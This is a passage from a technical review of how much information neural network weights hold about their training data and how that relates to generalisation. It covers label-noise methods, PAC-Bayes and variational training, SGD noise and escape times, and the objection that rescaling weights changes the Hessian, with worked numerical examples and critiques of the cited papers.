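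The regret, which is the difference between the prequential length and the final training loss, also estimates the information in the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the information the weights hold about the labels given the inputs. The proof assumes that the network gives its training labels at least the probability that an ideal observer would infer from the weights alone. This assumption can fail when the network underfits or when the weights nearly identify every label, the case studied in random-label experiments.

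The paper then trains 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measures how well different quantities track the gap between training and test loss. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with that gap, while a direct estimate of I(w;D), made by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the weights of networks trained on different subsets of the data, had a correlation of 0.25. The paper attributes the lower correlation to the difficulty of estimating densities in so many dimensions.

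The regret succeeds partly because it comes close to measuring the generalisation gap itself. Each block of labels is coded by a network that has not seen it, so the regret adds up losses on unseen data at growing dataset sizes and subtracts the final training loss. The result is stronger evidence that the available estimates of information in the weights are poor than that the information explains generalisation. The main comparison does not include a measure of flatness.

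### Information about wrong labels

Penalising I(w;D) also penalises useful information, and the harmful part depends on θ, the unknown parameter of the data. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) avoids θ by treating the data distribution as fixed. The harmful part then becomes I(w; y | x), the information the weights hold about the training labels beyond what the images determine.

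They prove that fitting noisy labels requires this information, whatever the training algorithm. For k classes, the expected training error rate r satisfies

r log(k − 1) + H(r) ≥ H(y | x) − I(w; y | x)/N,

where H(r) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability r, and H(y | x) is the entropy of a single label given its image. Suppose 80% of MNIST labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine digits. Each label then has an entropy of 2.26 nats. If the weights hold no information about the noise, the network must disagree with at least 80% of its training labels. If they hold 0.69 nats (one bit) per image, the minimum falls to 40.5%.

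Nobody can compute I(w; y | x) for a real network, so Harutyunyan and colleagues bound it. Labels influence the weights only through the gradients, so the label information in the weights is at most the sum of the label information in the gradients at each step. Penalising an estimate of that sum barely helped. A second method, LIMIT, worked much better. An auxiliary network predicts each gradient from the image and the classifier's current output, without that image's label, and the classifier trains only on the predicted gradients. The auxiliary network learns from the labels, but wrong labels are unpredictable, so as long as it does not memorise them, it learns the gradient that the correct label would usually produce.

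The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the best LIMIT variant and the best competing method in each row. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs, roughly 40% of them wrongly labelled.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Best competitor | Best LIMIT variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% wrong labels | 87.2 | 93.2 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels | 81.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
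| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong labels | 44.9 | 46.1 | 60.8 |
| Clothing1M | 68.9 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

LIMIT's gains are large for artificial noise, but for the real noise in Clothing1M they are negligible relative to the best competitor. Picking the best of several LIMIT variants also slightly inflates its results.

How much of the gain comes from low information is less clear. The auxiliary network learns from the labels, so the gradients it predicts carry some label information. Harutyunyan and colleagues limit this information by penalising the size of the predicted gradients. If those gradients have d components and a mean squared length of at most L², and noise of variance σ² is added, each step reveals at most (d/2) log(1 + L²/(dσ²)) nats. Their preferred variant adds no noise, which makes the bound infinite. The evidence that the weights hold little information is indirect. On MNIST with 80% wrong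 labels, LIMIT's training accuracy stayed near the ideal 20%, while dropout and weight decay only delayed memorisation. The main experiments measure accuracy, not flatness.

### The PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, returned to penalising all of I(w;D). Their estimate of it assumes a Gaussian prior and posterior, and takes little enough computation to track during training.

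1. The best prior is the average posterior, so its covariance should be the spread of trained weights over many possible training sets.
2. Resampling the training set imitates drawing new ones. Each example gets a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1.
3. Retraining on every resampled set would take too long. Influence functions, a classical approximation from statistics, predict the result instead: raising the weight of example j by 1 moves the minimum by about −H⁻¹gⱼ/N, where gⱼ is the gradient of that example's loss.
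4. Averaging over the resampled sets gives the covariance H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N, or roughly F⁻¹/N if H and F are close. Here H and F are averages over examples.
5. If the posterior covariance is proportional to the prior covariance, only one term of the KL divergence varies during training. It is proportional to N dᵀFd, where d is the vector from the pretrained weights to the trained ones.

The gradients in step 4 use the correct labels, so F is the empirical Fisher matrix.

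Wang and colleagues invert the ratio of determinants in the Gaussian KL divergence, printing log(det Σ_posterior/det Σ_prior) instead of log(det Σ_prior/det Σ_posterior). For a single weight with equal means, prior variance 1 and posterior variance 0.5, the correct value is 0.10 nats, but the printed formula gives −0.60, which is impossible for a KL divergence. With the printed sign, a more precisely stored weight would tend to hold less information, the reverse of the flat-minimum argument. The mistake does not affect the final estimate, because step 5 discards that term as a constant.

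Discarding the term removes the part of the information that a flat minimum reduces, which is how precisely each weight must be stored. Only a distance weighted by curvature remains. With the true Fisher matrix and a small d, N dᵀFd is about twice the total KL divergence between the predictions of the pretrained and the trained network on the training images, so it measures how much training has changed the predictions since the reference point.

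The published algorithm departs from the derivation in two ways. First, it squares the average gradient of each batch instead of the gradient of each example. Near a minimum, where the gradients average to about zero, this makes the estimate smaller by a factor of about the batch size. Second, it replaces the trained weights with the root mean square of their recent values, which is never negative. If the algorithm is implemented as written, a weight that stays at −0.5 counts as having moved by 1.

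Wang and colleagues used this estimate to track the training of a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. The information rose steeply in the first iterations, fell slowly, and began to rise again at the end. This happened with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid activation functions, whereas measurements based on activations had shown a fall only for some of them. Wang and colleagues interpreted the fall as the network compressing what it had learned, but it may have a simpler explanation. As a network fits its training data, the gradients shrink and so does F, which lowers the estimate even if the weights lose no information.

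Their results on random labels are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the estimated information in the weights rose with the proportion of corrupted labels, as it did for Achille and Soatto. But it fell as Wang and colleagues added more randomly labelled images, although the network still fitted nearly all of them. Memorising more labels should take more nats, as it did in the 2017 experiments. The estimate seems to follow the generalisation gap more closely than it follows the amount of information stored.

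They trained with the penalty using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step. If the noise variance is 2β times the learning rate and the learning rate shrinks slowly enough, the weights eventually become samples from the exponential-form optimum of the objective. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for VGG, a deep convolutional network.

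| Dataset | SGD | SGD with dropout | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.03 | 78.95 | 80.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.07 | 52.34 | 56.47 |
| STL-10 | 54.31 | 56.35 | 58.83 |
| SVHN | 93.57 | 93.61 | 93.88 |

The gain on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is within the margin of error. The other gains exceed it, but the baselines are weak. Wang and colleagues removed two blocks from VGG to fit it into memory. They also fixed the dropout rate at 0.1 while tuning the settings of their own method. A VGG network in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* had reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018, using data augmentation and batch normalisation. The table shows that the method improves an under-regularised network, but not whether the penalty would improve a well-tuned one.

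The prior covariance also comes from the training data, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound requires a prior fixed in advance. Flatness enters only through F, and the experiments do not measure flatness separately.

### Variational training at scale

Until recently the variational objective had a reputation for working only in small networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used an optimiser called IVON to train language models with the GPT-2 architecture and up to 773 million weights. They set the penalty strength β to its usual Bayesian value of 1, except when fine-tuning on small datasets.

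IVON keeps a mean and a variance for every weight. At each step it draws one set of weights from the posterior and uses the gradient there to update the means, much as the Adam optimiser does. It estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight as the gradient times the weight's displacement from its mean, divided by the weight's variance. If the gradient tends to be larger when a weight lies above its mean, the loss curves upwards in that direction. The new variance is 1/(N(h + δ)), where h is a running average of these estimates for the average loss and δ is the weight-decay strength. This is the optimal Gaussian variance from the 2019 derivations, with β = 1 and applied to each weight separately. One draw per step is enough, so training takes about as long as with Adam.

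| Model and data | AdamW | SGD | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 125 million weights (perplexity) | 18.1 | – | 17.9 |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million weights (perplexity) | 14.5 | – | 14.1 |
| GPT-2 design, 773 million weights (perplexity) | 13.0 | – | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (accuracy) | 75.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 64.1% | 74.5% | 75.1% |

AdamW is Adam with weight decay. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out text, so lower is better. The improvement for the largest language model is about 0.03 nats per token. In image classification, the gains are large over AdamW, which overfits these datasets, but around one percentage point or less over SGD. The IVON accuracies are computed by averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from the posterior. Using only the mean weights lowers them slightly.

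These results show that the variational objective need not ruin accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the gains come from limiting information. In the GPT-2 runs, IVON's training loss was as low as AdamW's or lower, so the gain in perplexity did not come from fitting the training text less closely. Shen and colleagues hypothesise that the image results come partly from a tendency of variational training to find flat minima. Their main experiments don't test this, although the optimiser already holds a curvature estimate for every weight.

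Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, measured flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They start from a known property of gradient descent without batch noise. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a step with learning rate η overshoots and raises the loss whenever h exceeds 2/η. In neural networks trained this way, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near it, so a larger learning rate leads to a flatter solution.

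Variational training lowers the ceiling. Suppose a weight lies at distance d from the minimum, and the gradient is an average over S noisy copies of the weight with noise variance σ². For one weight, the condition derived by Ghosh and colleagues for the expected loss to fall is equivalent to

h < (2/η) · d²/(d² + σ²/S).

With σ = d and a single draw, the largest stable curvature is half that of gradient descent. With four draws, it is 80% of the gradient descent value. More noise and fewer draws push training towards flatter regions.

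On CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue in a fully connected network stayed close to the predicted upper limit. The largest eigenvalue was smaller and test accuracy was higher after variational training than after gradient descent on the full dataset, in that network as well as in a ResNet-20 and a vision Transformer.

The experiment confirms that variational training can find flatter minima, but in the case Ghosh and colleagues analyse, the flatness comes from instability in training rather than from the information penalty. The penalty is constant there because the noise variance is fixed and the update contains no separate prior term. They report similar behaviour when training also adjusts the variances. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures curvature only in the sharpest direction, while the information in the weights depends on all directions, so a smaller eigenvalue does not show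 that the weights hold less information.

### How much there is to penalise in a language model

An information penalty can only help if the weights would otherwise store something harmful. The storage capacity measured by Morris and colleagues gives a rough idea of when that is likely. At their figure of 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 773 million weights could memorise about 1.9 billion nats. Shen and colleagues trained a model of that size on 49.2 billion tokens, which leaves 0.04 nats of storage per token processed, compared with a held-out loss of about 2.5 nats per token. Repeated text would raise the 0.04 figure, and the lower estimate of 0.8 bits per weight would reduce it more than fourfold.

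By contrast, the ResNet-18 image classifier, with 11 million weights, could hold about 27 million nats if it had the same capacity per weight. That is more than a hundred times what it takes to memorise all 50,000 CIFAR-100 labels. This may be why the penalty has shown clear effects on memorisation in image classifiers with noisy labels, but only a small gain in language-model pretraining. The capacity measurements do not involve flatness.

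## Whether stochastic gradient descent applies the penalty by itself

Few people train networks with an explicit information penalty, so if low information in the weights explains why ordinary networks generalise, something in ordinary training must keep it low. The usual candidate is the noise in SGD. The argument is that noise drives the weights out of sharp regions, and that weights in flat regions contain less information about the training set. Both claims depend on the shape of the noise.

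### A diffusion with a temperature

Write f(w) = L(w)/N for the average loss per example, since a learning rate usually refers to the average. An SGD step with learning rate η and batch size B is a step of −η∇f(w) plus noise with covariance η²D(w)/B, where D(w) is the covariance of the gradient across individual training examples. If the steps are small, the weights move roughly like a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions push it about:

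dw = −∇f(w) dt + √(2T D(w)) dW, with T = η/(2B).

Here dW is standard Gaussian noise and T is the temperature. Doubling the learning rate η or halving the batch size B doubles T. For η = 0.1 and B = 128, T is 0.00039.

Suppose D(w) is the identity matrix, so the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point (isotropic). The weights then settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−f(w)/T). The best posterior for the bottleneck objective is proportional to p(w) exp(−L(w)/β), and the two agree if the prior is uniform and β = NT. With 50,000 examples and the temperature above, β is 19.5. In this idealised case SGD would minimise the bottleneck objective with no penalty in the code, and the learning rate and batch size would set β, the weight on each nat of information.

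### Building the preference in

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the loss at w with the negative of the "local entropy", which also depends on the loss nearby. This let them look for flat regions without relying on the noise of SGD.

log ∫ exp(−f(w′) − ½γ‖w′ − w‖²) dw′.

The local entropy at w is log Z for a Gaussian prior centred at w with variance 1/γ, up to a constant. At a minimum with loss f\* and curvatures hᵢ, the negative local entropy is f\* + ½ Σ log(1 + hᵢ/γ), again up to a constant. The sum has the same form as the curvature penalty that Achille, Mbeng and Soatto derived in 2018.

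The parameter γ sets how large a region around the weights affects the objective. For example, one minimum might have loss 0 and curvature 100, and another loss 1 and curvature 1. With γ = 1, the objective is 2.31 at the sharp minimum and 1.35 at the flat one, so it is lower at the flat one despite the higher loss there. With γ = 100, the values are 0.35 and 1.00, so the objective is lower at the sharp one. Chaudhari and colleagues start with a small γ on most tasks and raise it during training.

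The gradient of the objective is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ over the distribution inside the integral. An inner loop of 5 to 20 SGLD steps estimates this average, and an outer step then moves w towards it. The noise in the inner loop is more than a thousand times smaller than sampling from that distribution requires. The inner loop is therefore close to ordinary SGD followed by averaging, as the paper notes.

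On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Entropy-SGD had a test error of 7.81%, compared with 7.71% for SGD. On a word-prediction task, it reached a perplexity of 77.7 after 25 passes through the data, compared with 78.6 after 55 passes for SGD. Entropy-SGD roughly matched SGD, sometimes with less computation, possibly because SGD already finds regions that are flat enough. In a small convolutional network trained in the usual way on MNIST, about 94% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were below 0.0001 in size, while the largest was almost 40. Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that their method generalises better than SGD, but only if no Hessian eigenvalue is close to zero. They call this assumption unrealistic, and it does not hold for the eigenvalues they measured.

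### What the steady state minimises

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, asked what SGD minimises when its noise is not isotropic. They assume that the weights settle into a unique steady distribution ρ(w), and define a potential Φ(w) = −T log ρ(w). They then prove that the distribution q of the weights moves steadily towards the minimum of

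E[Φ(w)] − T H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q. On a bounded set of weights, this is a bottleneck objective with a uniform prior and with Φ in place of the training loss.

Much of this is true by construction. Φ is defined from the steady distribution, so that distribution has to minimise the expression, as it would for any diffusion that reaches a steady state. The important question is how Φ relates to f, and Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the two are equal, up to a constant factor, only when the noise is isotropic.

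Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found it far from isotropic. The matrix D had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, so the noise pushes the weights in very few directions. They also trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' movements stayed correlated over long periods, instead of being random jitter around a minimum, and the gradient of the full loss stayed large. Chaudhari and Soatto attribute this to a part of the motion that carries the weights around closed loops.

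On a quadratic loss, the diffusion settles into a distribution that depends on the shape of the gradient noise. Along a direction with curvature h and gradient variance d, this distribution is a Gaussian with variance Td/h. If the noise is isotropic with d = 1, the variance is T/h, so the distribution is narrow in sharp directions and wide in flat ones. This is the optimal Gaussian posterior from the 2019 derivations, for β = NT and a wide prior. If instead the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, with d = h, the variance is T in every direction. The distributions in the valley and the bowl from the earlier examples then have the same size and shape, so the entropy term is the same for both.

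Noise proportional to the curvature is more realistic. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the noise covariance with the Hessian in a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999.

### How long SGD stays in a minimum

Achille and colleagues base their case on escape times instead of the steady state. To leave a minimum w\*, the weights have to climb over a saddle point w_s, the lowest pass to a neighbouring minimum. For isotropic noise and a small step size, a classical result from physics gives the expected time as

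(2π/|λ|) exp([𝓕(w_s) − 𝓕(w\*)]/T), with 𝓕(w) = loss + ½T log det F(w),

where λ is the negative curvature at the saddle and F is the Fisher matrix. The log-determinant term adds a factor of √(det F(w_s)/det F(w\*)). The valley has a determinant of 1 and the bowl 100, so with the same loss and the same saddle the weights stay in the valley ten times as long. This is also the ratio of their areas.

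The factor of ten does not depend on the temperature, but at a higher temperature flatness can outweigh a larger difference in loss. If the bowl is deeper than the valley by Δ, the weights still spend more time in the valley whenever T exceeds Δ/2.30. Smaller batches and larger learning rates raise the temperature, and Achille and colleagues predict that they lead to lower Fisher information.

They acknowledge that this formula does not apply to SGD, whose noise is anisotropic, but argue that only the tendency towards flatter minima matters, and cite Xie and colleagues for the anisotropic case. The formula of Xie and colleagues, for noise proportional to the Hessian, is

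(2π/|h_b|) exp[(Δ/T)(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)],

where Δ is now the height of the barrier, h_a and h_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the saddle, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. The determinant has gone. Take Δ = 0.1, s = 0.5 and T = 0.00039. A minimum with h_a = 10 then holds the weights about 100,000 times as long as one with h_a = 100. With isotropic noise, the same difference in one curvature gives a factor of 3.2.

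The pull towards flatness is therefore much stronger than in the isotropic case, but it depends only on the curvature along the way out. If the easiest exit from the valley runs along its steep direction, SGD leaves the valley sooner than the bowl, although the valley has the lower log-determinant. Since the log-determinant connects flatness to information under a wide prior, replacing it with the curvature along the exit weakens the argument more than Achille and colleagues suggest.

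A further complication is that the noise shrinks as the network fits its data. For squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to its prediction error. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a noise covariance of about (2f/B) times the Hessian, so noise vanishes when the training loss does. The escape rate then depends on the ratio of the losses at the saddle and the minimum, and not on their difference. It is proportional to

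[f(w_s)/f(w\*)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where h is the curvature along the escape route and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. For B = 128, η = 0.1, h = 100 and n = 2, the exponent is −12.8. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 gives a factor of about 1/7,000. Climbing the same height from a loss of 0.001 gives about 10⁻²⁶. Once the network fits its data almost perfectly, escape practically stops, however sharp the minimum.

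*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compared SGD with simulated noise in a two-dimensional example. Noise that grows with the loss reproduced how often SGD escaped from a minimum, but constant noise did not.

The formula of Mori and colleagues gives some support to the idea that SGD limits information. According to the formula, a minimum is unstable when n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 27.6 for the values above. Since each sharp direction adds to the information in the weights and flat ones add almost none, limiting the number of sharp directions also roughly limits the information. This limit applies only while enough training error remains to produce noise.

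### From flatness to mutual information

The second half of the 2019 argument connects a low Fisher matrix F to a low I(w;D). Achille and colleagues note that, at given weights, F depends on the training images but not on their labels, so every labelling of the same images has the same regions of low F. If SGD moves toward those regions whatever the labels are, training runs on different labels should end in similar regions of weight space, and the final weights reveal less about the training labels.

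However, F is evaluated at the trained weights, which depend on the labels. Consider a model with one weight w that gives one of two classes the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w) for every input. Its Fisher information is p(1 − p) per example. If the labels are evenly mixed, training leads to p = 0.5 and the Fisher information is 0.25. If 98% of the labels are the same, the Fisher information is 0.0196. F is the same function of the weights in both tasks, but the loss is low at different weights. SGD can bring the solutions for different labels together only where their regions of low loss overlap.

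To put a number on the link, Achille and colleagues imagine a Gaussian cloud with covariance βF⁻¹ around the solution w\*. For a dataset described by a single number, their approximation is

I(w;D) ≈ H(D) − ½ log(2πeβ/(s²F)),

where s is the distance w\* moves per unit change in the dataset. Blurring the weight by its cloud blurs our knowledge of the dataset by √(β/F)/s, and the formula subtracts the entropy of that blur from the entropy of the dataset. Suppose the dataset's number is uniform between −1 and 1, s = 1 and F/β = 100. The information is then 1.58 nats. Cutting F to a quarter, or halving s, removes 0.69 nats. On this account information is low when the minimum is flat, when the solution is stable under changes to the data, or both.

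The approximation assumes that the weights almost identify the dataset, but the case of interest is the one in which they reveal little about it. When more than one number describes the dataset, the product s²F becomes the determinant of a matrix. This determinant is zero if some change to the data leaves the solution unchanged, and the formula then gives minus infinity. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contain 154 million pixel values and a ResNet-18 has only 11 million weights, so this is bound to happen unless far fewer numbers describe the dataset.

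F and s are not independent either, as the one-parameter model that Achille and colleagues used as a test shows. Each dataset consists of N = 100 random numbers with variance 1 around a mean drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model predicts the mean as φ(w), where φ is a fixed function that takes the same value at many different w and is steepest near w = 0. Minima are therefore sharp near zero and flat further away. When the mean of the data changes a little, w\* moves by 1/φ′ times as much, where φ′ is the slope of φ at the solution. The Fisher information is proportional to Nφ′², so the slope cancels in the product s²F. For β = 1 and predictions with variance 1, the approximation gives 1.58 nats at every minimum, sharp or flat.

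The experiment nevertheless showed the predicted pattern. With smaller batches, SGD ended further from the sharp region around zero, and both the log-determinant of F and the estimated mutual information fell. Both were highest when the batch was the whole dataset. Since the slope cancels, the fall in mutual information probably has another cause. Small-batch training may end at a more random place, or the clouds at flat minima may be wide enough to reach neighbouring minima. The experiment is evidence that noisier training can lower I(w;D), but not that flatness is the reason.

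The 4,000 to 5,000 nats that Achille and colleagues report for the Gaussian measure also seem too large for a single weight. Under the best Gaussian prior centred on zero, the average information in one weight is the average of log(λ/σ), where λ and σ are the standard deviations of the prior and the posterior. To reach 4,000 nats, the prior would have to be about e⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as wide as the posterior. A hundred observations locate a mean to within about 0.1, which suggests that a weight holds only a few nats. The thousandfold gap between the reported figure and the mutual information may therefore be an artefact, although the trend with batch size does not depend on that figure.

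### Evidence from real networks

Achille and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data at several batch sizes. Smaller batches gave a much lower Fisher trace, as predicted, but they also meant more training steps, about 11,700 with a batch of 128 compared with about 1,470 with a batch of 1,024. The Fisher matrix shrinks as a classifier becomes confident and correct, so part of the difference may reflect how far training had progressed. The escape-time formula also uses the log-determinant of the Fisher matrix, which the trace does not determine.

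To test stability, they trained an All-CNN on the MNIST digits 2 to 9, then trained it further to tell 0 from 1 in two runs. Both runs used the same random seed, but one training image was replaced in the second. The final weights of the two runs were close together compared with the width of the minimum, so the weights held little information about that image. The test was a single pair of runs on an easy task.

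Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) test this more directly in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* by intervening on the Fisher trace. They trained image classifiers with learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one. The trace rose sharply early in training, and final test accuracy was up to nine percentage points lower, although the networks fitted almost all their training data. They then kept the trace down by penalising the squared length of the batch gradient, computed with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

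| Network and data | Best learning rate | Small learning rate | Small learning rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 52.57 | 56.73 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 71.32 | 79.66 |

The penalty more than made up for the small learning rate. When some training labels were wrong, it also slowed learning of the wrongly labelled examples more than of the others, as a limit on memorised information should. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute the effect of the learning rate to instability early in training, when the curvature approaches the largest value the learning rate allows, rather than to escape from minima. A penalty computed with labels drawn uniformly at random worked about as well, so the result may depend more on small gradients in general than on the Fisher matrix in particular.

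### What the noise selects for

More recent work derives the effect of SGD from its finite step size. A gradient step moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient. Following the slope continuously for a time η would move them by −ηg + ½η²Hg, because the gradient changes on the way. The two agree if the continuous path follows the loss plus (η/4)‖g‖², since the gradient of the extra term, ½ηHg, cancels the difference. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call the resulting objective the entropic loss. Averaged over random batches, and leaving out higher powers of η, it is

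f(w) + (η/4) E‖g_B‖²,

where g_B is the gradient on one batch. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so g_B is pure noise and the extra term equals ½T tr D(w). Ziyin and colleagues call the pull it exerts an entropic force. It steers the weights along a connected set of equally good solutions, with no barrier to climb.

If a classifier's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, D is close to the Hessian and the term becomes ½T times the trace of the Hessian, which is the rise in loss that Gaussian noise with variance T on every weight would cause. For T = 0.00039, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. In the formula from 2018, a prior with that standard deviation gives the same curvature penalty, as long as rᵢ is small. So under favourable conditions SGD applies something like the curvature part of the information penalty, but for a narrow prior, where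 the penalty depends on the trace rather than the log-determinant.

A toy model in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows where the log-determinant comes from. The loss is ½a(y)x² + c(y), a valley that runs along y and has curvature a(y) across it. Noise makes x fluctuate, which adds ½a′(y) times the variance of x to the average slope along y. If the noise has constant strength, the variance is proportional to 1/a, so the resulting force lowers log a, the log-determinant of the curvature across the valley. If the noise is proportional to a, as in the measurements of Xie and colleagues, the variance is constant and the force lowers a, which is the trace. In both cases the weights drift towards the wider part of the valley. This drift can stop them from descending the valley floor, which the paper calls entropic trapping.

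Neither result holds in general when a network has several outputs. For squared error, the sharpness of a well-fitted network is the sum over its outputs of the squared gradient of each output with respect to the weights. The entropic term multiplies each of these by the variance of the errors in that output. Suppose the error variances of two outputs are 1 and 100, and two solutions fit equally well:

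| Solution | Squared gradient, quiet output | Squared gradient, noisy output | Sharpness | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,010 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 62 | 260 |

SGD moves towards B, which has less gradient noise but is three times as sharp. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that "SGD has no inherent preference for flatter minima".

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. The network learns a linear rule from labels with random errors, and sharpness means the trace of the Hessian. Infinitely many solutions fit equally well, some of them arbitrarily sharp. The entropic loss selects solutions that all have the same sharpness, whatever the starting point. This sharpness is the lowest possible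 only if the label noise is independent across outputs and equally strong in each.

For a two-layer network with two outputs and the simplest rule, which copies the input, the lowest possible trace is 8. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, SGD's trace is 18.7. For a hundredfold imbalance it is 146. The paper's introduction describes sharpness as inversely proportional to the imbalance, but its theorem, formulas and experiments all show sharpness growing with the imbalance.

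Xu and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a Transformer, with both squared error and cross-entropy. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch training partway through, the sharpening stopped, so SGD's noise had caused it. They suggest that language modelling has a strong imbalance of this kind, because words like "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory covers small learning rates but not training near the largest stable curvature, where Ghosh and colleagues found that instability pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

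This weakens the first step of the argument linking SGD to low information. If SGD minimises gradient noise, it can end in a sharp region even when a flat one with the same loss is available, and the Gaussian measure of information is then higher than it would be in the flat region.

### Training without the noise

If the noise in stochastic gradient descent kept the information in the weights low, removing that noise should harm generalisation. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing every step on all 50,000 training images.

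| Training | Steps | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Also limiting the length of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Also a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

The gradient penalty is the term (η/4)‖g_B‖² from the entropic loss, computed on fixed blocks of images. Full-batch training closed the gap of about 20 points, of which some 18 came from longer training and from limiting the gradient, which mainly help the network fit the data. The penalty and the larger learning rate it allowed added less than two points. Adding random noise to the full gradient recovered little, with accuracy reaching 79.25% at best.

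These runs still used randomly shifted and mirrored images, which are another source of noise. Geiping and colleagues removed that too by fixing ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD 90.07%. The full-batch runs took ten times as many passes through the data, so the method is of theoretical, not practical, interest.

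If training has no randomness and starts from fixed weights, the final weights are a function of the training set. I(w;D) is then the entropy of the final weights, and any two datasets that lead to different weights are perfectly distinguishable. By this measure, the deterministic network holds as much information about the data as its weights can express, yet its accuracy is within a tenth of a percentage point of SGD's. Bounds that add up the information revealed by each noisy training step are not useful for such a network. The KL divergence to a prior can still be small, because the analyst adds noise to the final weights after training, and the width of that noise depends on the loss around those weights, however training reached them. Geiping and colleagues did not compute this divergence, but they plotted the loss along random directions around their solutions, and the landscape became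 visibly flatter as they added gradient limits and the penalty.

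## Rescaled weights and flat directions: two objections to measuring flatness by the Hessian

The derivations of 2017 and 2019 measured flatness by the Hessian at the trained weights. Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the Hessian almost arbitrarily without changing what the network computes. Also, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues in a large network are zero, and a single zero makes the log-determinant minus infinity. Both problems arise because many weight vectors compute the same function.

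### One function, two Hessians

A network with a single hidden ReLU unit computes f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x). With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(f(1) − 1)², which is zero for every pair of positive weights whose product is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error on any data.

Where the network fits exactly, the Hessian is the gradient of f multiplied by its own transpose. The gradient at x = 1 is (w₂, w₁), so the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

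The same thing happens in any ReLU network, because relu(αz) = α relu(z) for every positive α. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the curvature by α² for the incoming weights and multiplies it by α² for the outgoing ones. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalents that compute the same function but whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. The trace can also grow without limit, because at a minimum it is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue.

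The sharpness can also spread over many directions. In a network with several layers, one can shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge the smallest to compensate. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, this can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen level. With a rank of 50,000 and a smallest layer of 1,000 weights, at least 49,000 directions become sharp.

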